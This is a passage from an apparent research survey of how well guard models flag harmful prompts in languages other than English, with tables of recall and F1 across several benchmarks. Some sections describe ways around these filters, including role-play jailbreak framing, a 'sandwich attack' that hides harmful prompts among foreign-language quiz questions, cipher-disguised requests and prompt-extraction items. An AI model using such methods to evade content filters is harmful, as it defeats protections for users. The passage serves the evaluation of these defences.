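| PolyGuard 8B | 95.7 | 83.1 | 92% | 71% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 93.9 | 86.4 | 89% | 76% |

Llama Guard 3's recall is almost the same in English and in the other languages, but it misses about a third of harmful prompts in English. PolyGuard 7B has a larger gap between languages, but it still catches a larger share of harmful prompts in the other languages than Llama Guard 3 does in English. Recall across the three PolyGuard models differs by at most 2 points in English but by up to 13 in the other languages, so a larger model again helps mainly outside English.

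#### A second test of the same prompts

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested four of these models in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*. The English scores they report all convert to whole numbers out of 315, so they evidently counted every prompt as harmful, which makes the English recall exact. Recall is 90% in English and about 72% in the nine other languages for Aegis-Defensive, 86% and about 23% for MD-Judge, 67% and about 62% for Llama Guard 3, and 60% and about 46% for Llama Guard 2.

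The two teams' English F1 scores differ by less than 4 points for every model. GPT-4o must therefore have labelled nearly all the English prompts as harmful, and the choice of labels matters little on MultiJail.

Recall also falls sharply for guard models trained mainly on English. The same group tested several of these in *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025). On English prompts, the models' F1 scores imply a recall of 91% for WildGuard and GuardReasoner, and 77% for NVIDIA's Aegis-2.0. Averaged over Swahili, Italian and Korean, the scores imply a recall of roughly 34% for WildGuard, 64% for GuardReasoner and 11% for Aegis-2.0. These averages are slightly too low, because converting an average F1 understates average recall when scores differ between languages, but the error is far too small to explain the falls. GuardReasoner's recall falls much less than that of the other two. Reasoning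 may help, although the model was also trained on about four times as much data as Aegis-2.0.

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reports that PolyGuard 7B detected 82% of MultiJail prompts across all ten languages combined, compared with 67% for Llama Guard 3, 43% for WildGuard and 39% for DuoGuard. If WildGuard caught 91% in English, as in the *MrGuard* test, it must have averaged about 37% in the other nine languages.

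#### English text around the request

A further experiment from 2024 suggests that some models depend heavily on English. Yang and colleagues put an English jailbreak instruction, which tells the chatbot to play a character without rules, before each translated MultiJail prompt. MD-Judge then caught about 99% of the non-English prompts, up from 23% without the instruction. With jailbreak instructions in the same language as the prompt, it caught about 7%. The instructions also differed in wording, so language may not explain the whole difference. Still, MD-Judge was probably reacting to the English instruction rather than the request that followed it. Llama Guard 3's recall changed much less, from about 56% with English instructions to 52% with translated ones.

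#### Errors in the translations

People translated the MultiJail prompts, but some of the translations are wrong. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 1.9 million chatbot responses to these prompts. Overall translation quality explains little about which prompts get unusual results in a particular language, but severe mistranslations, confirmed by native speakers, produce some of the most extreme cases. The study covers chatbots, but a guard model can't be expected to flag a request that has lost its harmful meaning in translation either. A few such prompts could account for a gap as small as Llama Guard 3's, but not for the falls of 50 points or more in the table.

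#### Llama Guard 4

For Llama Guard 4, only scores averaged across languages are available. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 of 73.6 on MultiJail, against 78.0 for Llama Guard 3. On Aya Red-teaming, a collection of harmful prompts in eight languages, the scores are 70.0 and 80.9. If every prompt counts as harmful, these scores imply that Llama Guard 4 catches about 58% of prompts on MultiJail and 54% on Aya, while Llama Guard 3 catches 64% and 68%. The averages show that the newer model misses more, but not whether its recall drops further outside English.

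### Results by resource tier

The 2024 study also compares resource tiers directly, though only for Aegis-Defensive. Yang and colleagues translated three English test sets with Google Translate into eight languages, again grouped by CommonCrawl share. The high-resource group is Chinese, German and Russian, the medium-resource group is Arabic, Korean and Indonesian, and the low-resource group is Bengali and Swahili.

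| Aegis-Defensive, F1 for prompts | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85.0 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 66.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.3 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 52.2 |
| ToxicChat | 63.8 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 23.1 |

The scores fall from tier to tier on every set. In the low-resource languages, the model's F1 is about three quarters of its English F1 on the first two sets, but only 36% of it on ToxicChat. Aegis-Defensive was trained on other examples from the Aegis collection, which may explain why it does best on the Aegis set.

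On the Aegis set, the model also wrongly flags many more safe prompts in the low-resource languages. Some of the 18-point drop in F1 must come from these false positives, so recall may have fallen less than the drop suggests.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an English-trained classifier that missed far more harmful prompts when they were translated. Its developers added translations of harmful prompts to the training data, but not of safe ones. The new classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged a Chinese remark about nice weather as harmful with almost complete confidence. On a test set with only harmful prompts, such a model would appear to have closed the language gap.

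### XSafety

XSafety is the only test on which nearly every model seems to fail outside English. Wang, Tu and colleagues built it for *All Languages Matter* (2023), with 14 categories of 200 items each, in ten languages. They took one category from an English set and 13 from a Chinese safety benchmark, removing items tied to Chinese culture. Professional translators proofread the machine-translated items twice, changing 15.5% the first time and 3.4% the second.

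In Kumar and colleagues' tests, which again use GPT-4o's labels, the eight open models lose 47% to 75% of their English F1. PolyGuard 7B falls from 72.1 to 35.3. Llama Guard 3 falls from 60.8 to 25.7, though it loses less than 2 points on MultiJail.

#### The mix of items

Many XSafety items are not harmful requests in themselves. One category consists of quiz questions about physical safety, and another consists of requests for the chatbot to reveal its own instructions. Other items express distress or present a bad opinion. A guard model could reasonably pass many of these, so counting every item as harmful lowers its measured recall. The 2024 tests count all 14 categories as harmful, and Llama Guard 3's F1 in English is 42.7, which means it flags 27% of the items. *MrGuard* uses only six categories, including crime, insults and discrimination, and Llama Guard 3's score there implies a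 recall of 48%.

The mix of items can't explain a fall between languages, however, because every language has translations of the same items.

#### The labels

The 2024 study offers a way to check the labels. When every item counts as harmful, recall is simply the share of items that a model flags. The next table sets these shares beside the F1 scores that Kumar and colleagues obtained with GPT-4o's labels. The last column gives the F1 of a model that flags items at random. If it flags a share $f$ of the items and a share $p$ is harmful, its score is

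$$F1 = \frac{2pf}{p+f}$$

Kumar and colleagues do not publish $p$. The table assumes 25%, which fits the scores well.

| Model | Items flagged, English | Items flagged, other languages | F1 with GPT-4o's labels, English | F1 with GPT-4o's labels, other languages | F1 of random flagging, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 51% | 58% | 66.6 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 27% | 25% | 60.8 | 25.7 | 24.8 |
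| Llama Guard 2 | 22% | 20% | 53.7 | 22.3 | 22.0 |
| MD-Judge | 41% | 17% | 69.0 | 17.2 | 20.0 |

Outside English, all four models score within 3 points of random flagging, but three of them flag about as many items as in English, or more. If the labels were right, Llama Guard 3 would be flagging about as many items in French and German as in English, but which items it flagged would be almost random. That is very hard to believe given its results on MultiJail and PolyGuardPrompts.

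More likely, many of the labels outside English don't match their items, perhaps because the translated files list the items in a different order. This is an inference from two teams' published scores, and the assumed 25% harmful share was fitted rather than measured. If the share were smaller, the models would do somewhat better than chance, but still far worse than in English.

Another result supports this. Verma and colleagues report that PolyGuard 7B reaches 96% accuracy on XSafety across all ten languages, which it could not do if it failed on most of the non-English items. The teams clearly counted different things as correct, and that choice affects the scores more than the language does.

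#### The effect of language

Some models do lose recall on XSafety when the labels can't be at fault. With every item counted as harmful, MD-Judge's recall falls from 41% in English to 17% elsewhere, while Llama Guard 3 loses only 3 points and Aegis-Defensive gains 7. The six-category test by Yang and colleagues gives similar results for Hindi, French and Japanese together:

| Model | Recall, English | Approximate recall, Hindi, French and Japanese |
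|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84% | 44% |
| DuoGuard | 61% | 45% |
| Aegis-2.0 | 50% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48% | 44% |

Of these four, WildGuard has by far the highest recall in English, but it does no better than Llama Guard 3 in the other languages. This agrees with the MultiJail results and is a better guide to the language gap than the near-universal sharp drop in recall with GPT-4o's labels. PolyGuard's drop in particular should not count as evidence that it misses harmful requests outside English.

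### Code-switched text

People who speak several languages often mix them in one message, and guard models usually handle such code-switched text better than full translations. Kumar and colleagues tested guard models on two code-switched sets. On the first, CSRT, which mixes up to ten languages within each MultiJail prompt, PolyGuard 7B's F1 falls from 94.1 in English to 88.6, MD-Judge's from 91.2 to 50.0 and DuoGuard's from 89.2 to about 53 (the paper's table appears to swap two of DuoGuard's scores), while Llama Guard 3 stays at about 80. The second set is a version of the Aegis test that mixes English with one other language. PolyGuard 7B scores 87.9 in English, 83.0 in translation and 85.1 on mixed text; Llama Guard 3 scores 67.4, 62.2 and 66.9; and MD-Judge scores 83.0, 42.5 and 74.1. The models can probably recognise many of the requests from the remaining English words.

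Mixing languages can also hide a harmful request. A "sandwich attack" places a harmful prompt between harmless questions in another language. Yang and colleagues surrounded MultiJail prompts with Vietnamese quiz questions. Llama Guard 3 has only a small language gap on single prompts, but its average F1 fell from 77.1 to 8.7 under this attack, which implies a recall of about 5%. DuoGuard caught almost nothing. WildGuard's F1 fell from 62.8 to 45.6, and GuardReasoner's only from 85.1 to 78.8. The test has no version with the harmless questions in English, so the extra text may account for more of the drop than the Vietnamese does.

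### Recall loss by resource tier

Of these tests, only SimpleSafetyTests gives recall for each tier. By the CommonCrawl cut-offs, French, Chinese and Japanese are high-resource languages, Hindi is medium-resource and Bengali is low-resource. Across the five models, the median loss of recall relative to English is 7 points in the high-resource languages, 5 in Hindi and 12 in Bengali, where losses range from 7 to 37. Its requests are simple, so harder ones could produce larger losses. Bengali also doesn't represent all low-resource languages, many of which have far less text.

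By a rough estimate, PolyGuard 7B's average F1 on MultiJail is 7 to 22 points lower in the three low-resource languages than in English. This assumes that the model does no better in the high- and medium-resource languages than in English, which puts its low-resource average at 71 or more, and that this average is no higher than its average for all nine languages.

The table shows how many points each model's score falls below its English score. A minus sign means the score is higher than in English. Scores are recall (R) or F1, and a dash means there is no test figure. The recall figures for MultiJail and XSafety come from average F1 scores, so the true losses may be slightly smaller.

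| Test set | Model | English score | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | All other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Llama Guard 3-1B | 98 (R) | 13 (R) | 10 (R) | 37 (R) | 17 (R) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Llama Guard 3-8B | 98 (R) | 7 (R) | 5 (R) | 7 (R) | 6 (R) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | ShieldGemma 2B | 52 (R) | 7 (R) | 8 (R) | 17 (R) | 9 (R) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | ShieldGemma 9B | 83 (R) | 1 (R) | 4 (R) | 9 (R) | 3 (R) |
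| SimpleSafetyTests | GuardReasoner 3B | 97 (R) | 3 (R) | 2 (R) | 12 (R) | 5 (R) |
| MultiJail | Llama Guard 3-8B | 67 (R) | – | – | – | 5 (R) |
| MultiJail | Aegis-Defensive | 90 (R) | – | – | – | 17 (R) |
| MultiJail | MD-Judge | 86 (R) | – | – | – | 63 (R) |
| MultiJail | PolyGuard 7B | 94 (F1) | – | – | 7 to 22 (F1, estimate) | 7 (F1) |
| MultiJail | PolyGuard 0.5B | 94 (F1) | – | – | – | 21 (F1) |
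| MultiJail | DuoGuard | 89 (F1) | – | – | – | 47 (F1) |
| XSafety, all items harmful | Llama Guard 3-8B | 27 (R) | – | – | – | 3 (R) |
| XSafety, all items harmful | Aegis-Defensive | 51 (R) | – | – | – | −7 (R) |
| XSafety, all items harmful | MD-Judge | 41 (R) | – | – | – | 25 (R) |
| Aegis | Aegis-Defensive | 85 (F1) | 2 (F1) | 7 (F1) | 18 (F1) | 6 (F1) |
| OpenAI Moderation | Aegis-Defensive | 69 (F1) | 5 (F1) | 8 (F1) | 17 (F1) | 9 (F1) |
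| ToxicChat | Aegis-Defensive | 64 (F1) | 10 (F1) | 19 (F1) | 41 (F1) | 20 (F1) |
| Any of these | Llama Guard 4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Any of these | Qwen3Guard | – | – | – | – | – |

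## Studies of Southeast Asian languages

Two research groups have built large tests of guard models in Southeast Asian languages. One machine-translated English prompts into nine languages, including Lao and Khmer. The other hired native speakers to correct translations and to write new prompts about their own countries in English and the local language. These paired prompts help show whether a guard model misses a harmful request because it does not understand the language or because it does not recognise the local harm.

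### SEALGuard

In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SEALSBench from 29,604 English prompts, which they translated with Google Translate into Indonesian, Malay, Vietnamese, Thai, Tagalog, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Chinese. Of the English prompts, 18,846 are safe everyday instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training chatbots, and 8,959 are harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection. The remaining 1,799 are harmful requests from four other sets, which the researchers disguised as jailbreaks using role-play, ciphers or code. SEALSBench has 296,040 prompts in total, and 90% of them form the test set.

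On ordinary harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3-8B has a recall of 59% in English and an average of 50% in the nine other languages. The recall of OpenAI's commercial moderation service falls from 60% to 29%. Llama Guard's recall on jailbreaks is 41% across all ten languages. Shan and colleagues compare this with its 59% recall on ordinary English prompts, so the 18-point difference combines the effects of language and jailbreaking.

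The paper shows scores for individual languages only in a chart of F1, so the nine-language average could hide very low recall in some of them. If Llama Guard 3-8B had the same recall in the other six languages as in English, its average recall in Burmese, Khmer and Lao would be only 31%.

The next table covers all ten languages and includes the jailbreaks. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision and the number of prompts.

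| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 45% | 36% | 40% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 49% | 91% | 64% | 3% |
| SEALGuard | 97% | 99% | 98% | 0.6% |

The 1B model flags safe prompts as often as harmful ones, so it does no better than chance. The same model caught 98% of the English prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, so the most likely explanation is a fault in how Shan and colleagues ran it. Its recall is 45% in both English and the other languages, but given the chance-level results, this is not evidence that it works equally well across languages.

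SEALGuard is a 7-billion-parameter Southeast Asian chat model that Shan and colleagues fine-tuned on 14,800 prompts from the benchmark. It has the highest F1 in all ten languages, including English. The paper does not report English recall separately, but it must be at least 72%. Every language has the same number of test prompts, so English recall would be 72% if all of SEALGuard's misses were in English.

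These results probably overstate how well SEALGuard would work in practice. Its training and test prompts come from the same collections, and all the safe prompts come from one collection that supplies no harmful ones. A model can do well on such a test by learning to tell the collections apart.

### A benchmark with local prompts

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) has three parts and covers English and seven other languages, one for each of seven countries: Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese, Burmese and, for Singapore, Tamil.

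| Part | Where the prompts come from | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| General | 600 English prompts with replies from three existing sets; native speakers edited Google's translations | 349 harmful and 251 safe prompts, the same in every language |
| In the wild | Native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts on the same local subject, in English and their own language | Half harmful, as the writers intended |
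| Content generation | Templates filled with things not to do in each country, written in English and then translated by professionals | Four annotators voted safe, sensitive or harmful |

The general part mainly tests whether a model can read the language. The other two parts also test whether it recognises local harms. Their English versions show how difficult these parts remain without a language barrier.

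Annotators agreed less on the "sensitive" label than on the other two. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, for example, while others did not. Items without a clear majority were also labeled "sensitive". Guard models give only two labels, so Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive replies as harmful.

### Translated general prompts

The same team later built its own guard model, which *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tests on this benchmark. The Qwen3Guard and SEA-Guard scores by language come from that paper. The table gives F1 on the general prompts.

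| Language | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma 9B | PolyGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B | SEA-Guard 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.1 | 79.4 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Vietnamese | 81.2 | 74.7 | 62.0 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| Indonesian | 80.8 | 75.2 | 62.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| Thai | 79.5 | 75.5 | 62.2 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 86.3 |
| Malay | 78.1 | 68.6 | 59.3 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
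| Tagalog | 77.9 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 87.6 |
| Tamil | 78.2 | 73.1 | 54.9 | 72.2 | 81.2 | 85.3 |
| Burmese | 69.2 | 67.8 | 32.6 | 72.1 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

A model that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score of 73.6, because 349 of the 600 prompts are harmful, so several of the Tamil and Burmese scores are worse than they look. Both papers also publish false positive rates, which can be combined with the F1 scores and the number of harmful prompts to calculate recall.

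Each cell below gives recall first and then the false positive rate, both in percent.

| Language | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma 9B | PolyGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B | SEA-Guard 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79 / 12 | 70 / 9 | 57 / 14 | 93 / 34 | 89 / 21 | 96 / 30 |
| Vietnamese | 74 / 12 | 63 / 8 | 48 / 11 | 91 / 35 | 89 / 25 | 92 / 25 |
| Indonesian | 73 / 12 | 65 / 10 | 48 / 9 | 91 / 37 | 88 / 28 | 93 / 31 |
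| Thai | 71 / 12 | 66 / 11 | 48 / 9 | 90 / 36 | 86 / 24 | 92 / 29 |
| Malay | 70 / 13 | 57 / 14 | 45 / 10 | 91 / 36 | 87 / 29 | 94 / 30 |
| Tagalog | 71 / 15 | 67 / 25 | 47 / 12 | 85 / 36 | 84 / 29 | 94 / 29 |
| Tamil | 69 / 11 | 76 / 45 | 41 / 10 | 70 / 32 | 80 / 24 | 90 / 30 |
| Burmese | 57 / 11 | 65 / 36 | 21 / 8 | 77 / 51 | 76 / 22 | 85 / 29 |

Llama Guard 3-8B's recall is 9 points lower on average outside English, the same drop as on SEALSBench. The drop is 22 points in Burmese and about 4 in Vietnamese. The prompts and labels are the same in every language, so a difference in policy can't explain these drops.

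Llama Guard 4 has a higher recall in Tamil than in English, but only because it flags far more prompts in Tamil, including 45% of the safe ones. PolyGuard similarly flags half of the safe prompts in Burmese. A different threshold would not fix Llama Guard 4's problem, because its area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, falls from 92.6 in English to 76.2 in Tamil and 75.4 in Burmese. Random scores would give about 58.

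Smaller models do much worse in Burmese. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3-1B catches 73% of harmful prompts in English and 10% in Burmese. The half-billion-parameter PolyGuard catches 90% in English and 13% in Burmese.

Burmese is also hard when the models classify replies. Recall falls from 73% to 44% for Llama Guard 3-8B and from 67% to 33% for Llama Guard 4, but only from 92% to 86% for Qwen3Guard.

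### Local subjects in English and in the local language

The in-the-wild prompts mention local festivals, places, public figures and customs. Each cell gives recall on the English prompts, then on the local-language prompts.

| Country and language | Llama Guard 3-8B | PolyGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B | SEA-Guard 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Tamil | 61 / 56 | 78 / 50 | 76 / 67 | 86 / 81 |
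| Thailand, Thai | 32 / 36 | 71 / 76 | 69 / 68 | 83 / 76 |
| Philippines, Tagalog | 72 / 66 | 91 / 82 | 93 / 84 | 99 / 97 |
| Malaysia, Malay | 55 / 49 | 79 / 79 | 78 / 85 | 90 / 87 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 61 / 61 | 80 / 80 | 77 / 82 | 92 / 88 |
| Myanmar, Burmese | 75 / 48 | 90 / 77 | 87 / 69 | 96 / 85 |
| Vietnam, Vietnamese | 63 / 65 | 82 / 76 | 78 / 77 | 85 / 77 |

The two kinds of failure are clearest in the results for Thailand and Myanmar. Llama Guard 3 catches only about a third of the harmful prompts about Thailand in either English or Thai, so language isn't the main obstacle. It catches three quarters of the harmful prompts about Myanmar in English but fewer than half in Burmese, so that failure is mostly due to language. Translating messages into English before checking them might therefore help a lot with Burmese but not with Thai.

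The Thai result partly reflects a broader definition of harm. The writers' guidelines classed local taboos and misinformation as harmful, but Llama Guard has no general category for either. Llama Guard 3 passed a request to mock a Bangkok museum as creepy and one for rude ways to scold subordinates. Thai annotators considered both harmful, but some operators would allow them. Llama Guard 3's low recall on toxic Thai tweets may have a similar cause.

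Averaged over the seven countries, Llama Guard 3's recall in English falls from 79% on the general prompts to 60% on the prompts about local subjects. Qwen3Guard's falls from 89% to 80%, and PolyGuard's from 93% to 82%. For all three, recall drops more when the prompts switch to local subjects than when the general prompts are translated.

Tasawong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that guard models handle local references well when the intent is clear. They base this on the area under the precision-recall curve. For Llama Guard 3, the area is 97.3 on the English in-the-wild prompts and 93.9 on the general ones. The model gives most harmful prompts higher scores than safe ones, but many of those scores are below the usual threshold of 0.5. ShieldGemma 2B is an extreme case, with an area of 95.8 even though it catches only about 13% of the harmful prompts.

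Lowering the threshold can therefore fix much of this problem without retraining. On the benchmark, F1 for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B peaks at a threshold of about 0.1. Llama Guard 3 flags almost none of the safe local prompts in English, so there is room to lower its threshold, although this would increase false positives on general prompts.

### Requests about local taboos

The content-generation prompts are harder because the harm often depends on a custom that is not explained in the prompt. One is a question about how to violate the traditions of giving alms in Myanmar. Annotators labelled it harmful, but Llama Guard 3 passed it. The model also flagged a request that the annotators considered safe, for a newsletter claiming that people may touch Buddhist monks without permission.

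The table pools the seven countries, with 335 harmful prompts in English and the same 335 in translation. The false positive rates treat sensitive prompts as safe, as the benchmark does.

| Model | Recall, English | False positive rate, English | Recall, local languages | False positive rate, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 50% | 11% | 50% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37% | 10% | 55% | 45% |
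| ShieldGemma 9B | 43% | 10% | 29% | 3% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87% | 50% | 86% | 62% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79% | 36% | 81% | 46% |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 93% | 57% | 90% | 50% |

Llama Guard 3 misses half the harmful requests even in English, and translation doesn't change its recall. PolyGuard and SEA-Guard miss far fewer, but they flag at least half the prompts they should pass. No model here combines high recall with a low false positive rate in either language version.

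Many of the false positives are sensitive prompts, which make up two thirds of the prompts the benchmark counts as safe. Language still affects accuracy, but here mostly by increasing false positives. PolyGuard flags 24% of the clearly safe prompts in English and 46% in the local languages, while Llama Guard 3 flags 2% in English and 8% in the local languages.

Tasawong and colleagues report that the average area under the precision-recall curve is about 36 points lower on these prompts than on the in-the-wild prompts. That gap overstates the difference in difficulty. Half of the in-the-wild prompts are harmful, compared with only 22% of these, and a lower share of harmful prompts reduces the area even if a model's recall and false positive rate stay the same. The results for Myanmar mean very little, because only eight of its 215 prompts in each language are harmful.

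The researchers also tried telling three general chat models to consider the country's norms. This raised the area under the curve in the local languages by 7.3 points for a Gemma model trained further on Southeast Asian text, but Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o got slightly worse. The instruction probably helps only if the model already knows those norms.

### SEA-Guard against the general models

SEA-Guard comes in sizes of 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. Tasawong and colleagues trained it on synthetic prompts and replies about 53 subjects, from food to elections, with about 870,000 examples per Southeast Asian language. A language model judged each example ten times, and the combined judgments became the label. Native speakers then checked a sample of 3,200 examples and found both the writing and the label poor in 8% of them. Most of these were in Burmese.

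The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for English, followed by the average over the Southeast Asian languages. These are the paper's summary figures, which differ by a few points from the averages in its detailed tables.

| Test | SEA-Guard 12B | Qwen3Guard 8B | ShieldGemma 27B | Llama Guard 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 95.9 / 93.6 | 94.8 / 91.0 | 86.0 / 82.5 | 93.9 / 90.4 |
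| General replies | 90.8 / 89.4 | 92.0 / 89.7 | 78.8 / 78.3 | 92.1 / 86.9 |
| In-the-wild prompts | 99.5 / 99.0 | 98.7 / 98.0 | 98.0 / 96.0 | 97.4 / 95.6 |
| Taboo prompts | 59.7 / 61.7 | 54.2 / 47.6 | 58.7 / 59.4 | 55.4 / 44.1 |
| Taboo replies | 75.4 / 73.2 | 74.4 / 71.1 | 62.8 / 58.2 | 68.0 / 65.2 |
| SEALSBench prompts | 98.9 / 96.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 | 97.9 / 93.6 | 90.8 / 81.8 |

SEA-Guard's largest lead over Qwen3Guard is 14 points, on taboo prompts in the local languages. ShieldGemma 27B, which Google offers only for English, scores within about 2 points of SEA-Guard on those prompts. SEA-Guard is slightly behind Qwen3Guard on general replies in both columns.

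SEA-Guard's lead can look much larger in F1 than in area under the curve. On taboo replies in English, SEA-Guard 12B averages an F1 of 68.2 and Qwen3Guard 38.1, although their areas under the curve are almost the same. SEA-Guard flags more replies at its default threshold, which raises its F1 on a test that counts sensitive replies as harmful.

The first five rows come from the SEA-Guard team's own benchmark, which gives SEA-Guard an advantage. The model's training data covers the same seven countries and uses the same three labels as the benchmark, so it learned a similar definition of harm. The team also tried other base models and kept those that did well on the test sets, which tends to inflate the final scores.

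SEALSBench is a fairer comparison because another team built it. SEA-Guard 12B still leads on this benchmark, by 2.5 points over Qwen3Guard in the Southeast Asian languages and by 15 over Llama Guard 3. But Tasawong and colleagues describe SEALSBench as a translation of WildGuardMix, which contradicts Shan and colleagues' account. Tasawong and colleagues also write that no benchmark exists for Lao or Khmer, though SEALSBench covers both, so their average may leave these languages out. They did not test SEALGuard.

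Their comparison of text guard models also omits general chat models used as classifiers. In the team's earlier test, Google's Gemma 3 27B, without guard-model training, had an area of 65.8 on taboo prompts in English and 65.3 in the local languages, higher than SEA-Guard 12B's. However, Gemma is more than twice as large and wrongly flags 44% of the prompts in English and 59% in the local languages.

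## Studies of African, South Asian, Arabic and Polish text

A low score outside English can come from poor command of the language or from a different definition of harm. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes in *UbuntuGuard* by giving guard models a written policy in either English or one of ten African languages. For South Asia, *IndicGuard* compares two guard models in eleven languages, and *BanglaShield* tests three on Bengali in different scripts. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) translated five English test sets into Arabic for *FanarGuard*, while Krasnodębska and colleagues built their test from Polish text.

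The table shows the size of each test and the source of its labels. Only the Bengali study gives a false positive rate for each released guard model it tests.

| Languages | Test items per language | Source of the labels | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten African languages and English | 39 to 435; 2,449 in English | The instructions under which language models wrote each dialogue | Not given |
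| Ten South Asian languages and English | 1,964 | People and language models, before translation | Only on a separate test |
| Bengali in three written forms | 2,049 | Fixed rules that convert the categories of six older datasets | Given |
| Arabic and English | 446 to about 33,400, in five sets | Mostly people, for the English originals | Not given |
| Polish | 900 | Three annotators who corrected Llama Guard's labels | Not given |

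### Policies in ten African languages

Llama Guard 3 and most other guard models apply the policy they learned in training. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard take a policy as input with each conversation, so an operator can write different rules for Kenya and Ghana without retraining the model.

Abdullahi and colleagues started from English questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written for a project led by Google. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a chatbot, and two other language models then wrote short dialogues, some that follow the rules and some that break them. In one example, a Nigerian user asks about becoming a pastor because pastors are said to be rich, and the chatbot replies that starting a ministry can be lucrative. This reply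 breaks a rule against presenting the job as a way to get rich quickly, though few general safety policies would forbid it.

The researchers used Google Translate to translate the policies and dialogues into African languages. A GPT-based scorer rated the translations out of 100, and the researchers kept a pair only if the policy and the dialogue both scored above 70. They chose this cut-off after four native speakers, one each of Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, each reviewed 20 pairs. The researchers dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because its translations scored close to zero.

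| Language | Country | Pairs before filtering | Test pairs | Average policy translation score before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Kenya | 435 | 435 | 93 |
| Ewe | Ghana | 345 | 345 | 95 |
| Zulu | South Africa | 344 | 318 | 83 |
| Akan | Ghana | 313 | 313 | 95 |
| Hausa | Nigeria | 468 | 278 | 66 |
| Xhosa | South Africa | 391 | 263 | 70 |
| Yoruba | Nigeria | 317 | 144 | 54 |
| Igbo | Nigeria | 388 | 98 | 43 |
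| Luganda | Uganda | 166 | 74 | 62 |
| Nyanja | Malawi | 144 | 39 | 49 |

The next table gives F1 under three conditions, with the African languages combined. The first four models apply a fixed policy, the next three are guard models that take a policy as input, and the last two are general chat models.

| Model | All in English | African dialogue, English policy | All in the African language | Fall from first to last |
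|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 | 12.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 | 21.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 19.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 | 19.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 | 22.0 |
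| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 17.8 |

About half of the dialogues break the rules, so a model that flagged all of them would have an F1 of about 67. Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard score lower than that even in English. They were trained on other definitions of harm, so their scores are a poor measure of how well they handle Swahili or Zulu. PolyGuard's F1 rises slightly in the African languages, but this could be because it flags more dialogues there, including safe ones.

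Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also get different scores when only the language of the policy changes. Their verdicts would stay the same if the policy were not in their input, so the researchers probably included it, which may have reduced the models' accuracy.

gpt-oss-safeguard 20B handles the task almost perfectly in English. Translating the dialogue lowers its F1 by 12 points, and translating the policy too lowers it by another 7. The scores imply a recall of at least 95% in English and 64% when everything is in the African language. An operator could avoid part of the loss by writing the policy in English. DynaGuard shows the opposite pattern and does better when the policy is in the same language as the dialogue.

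The larger gpt-oss-safeguard does much worse than the smaller one when everything is in the African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training tied it too closely to English patterns. That can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI's general gpt-oss model of the same size, which didn't have this training, also drops to 64.6. Both 120-billion-parameter models score lower than their 20-billion-parameter versions in every condition.

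#### Error rates by language

The paper discusses error rates rather than F1 for individual languages. When both texts are in the local language, the models get 24% of the pairs wrong in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. With an English policy, they get 19% wrong in Swahili and 41% in Ewe. Random guessing would get about 50% wrong. These averages cover only some of the models. The Nyanja rate comes from just 39 pairs, so its margin of error could be as large as 16 points, compared with about 4 for Swahili.

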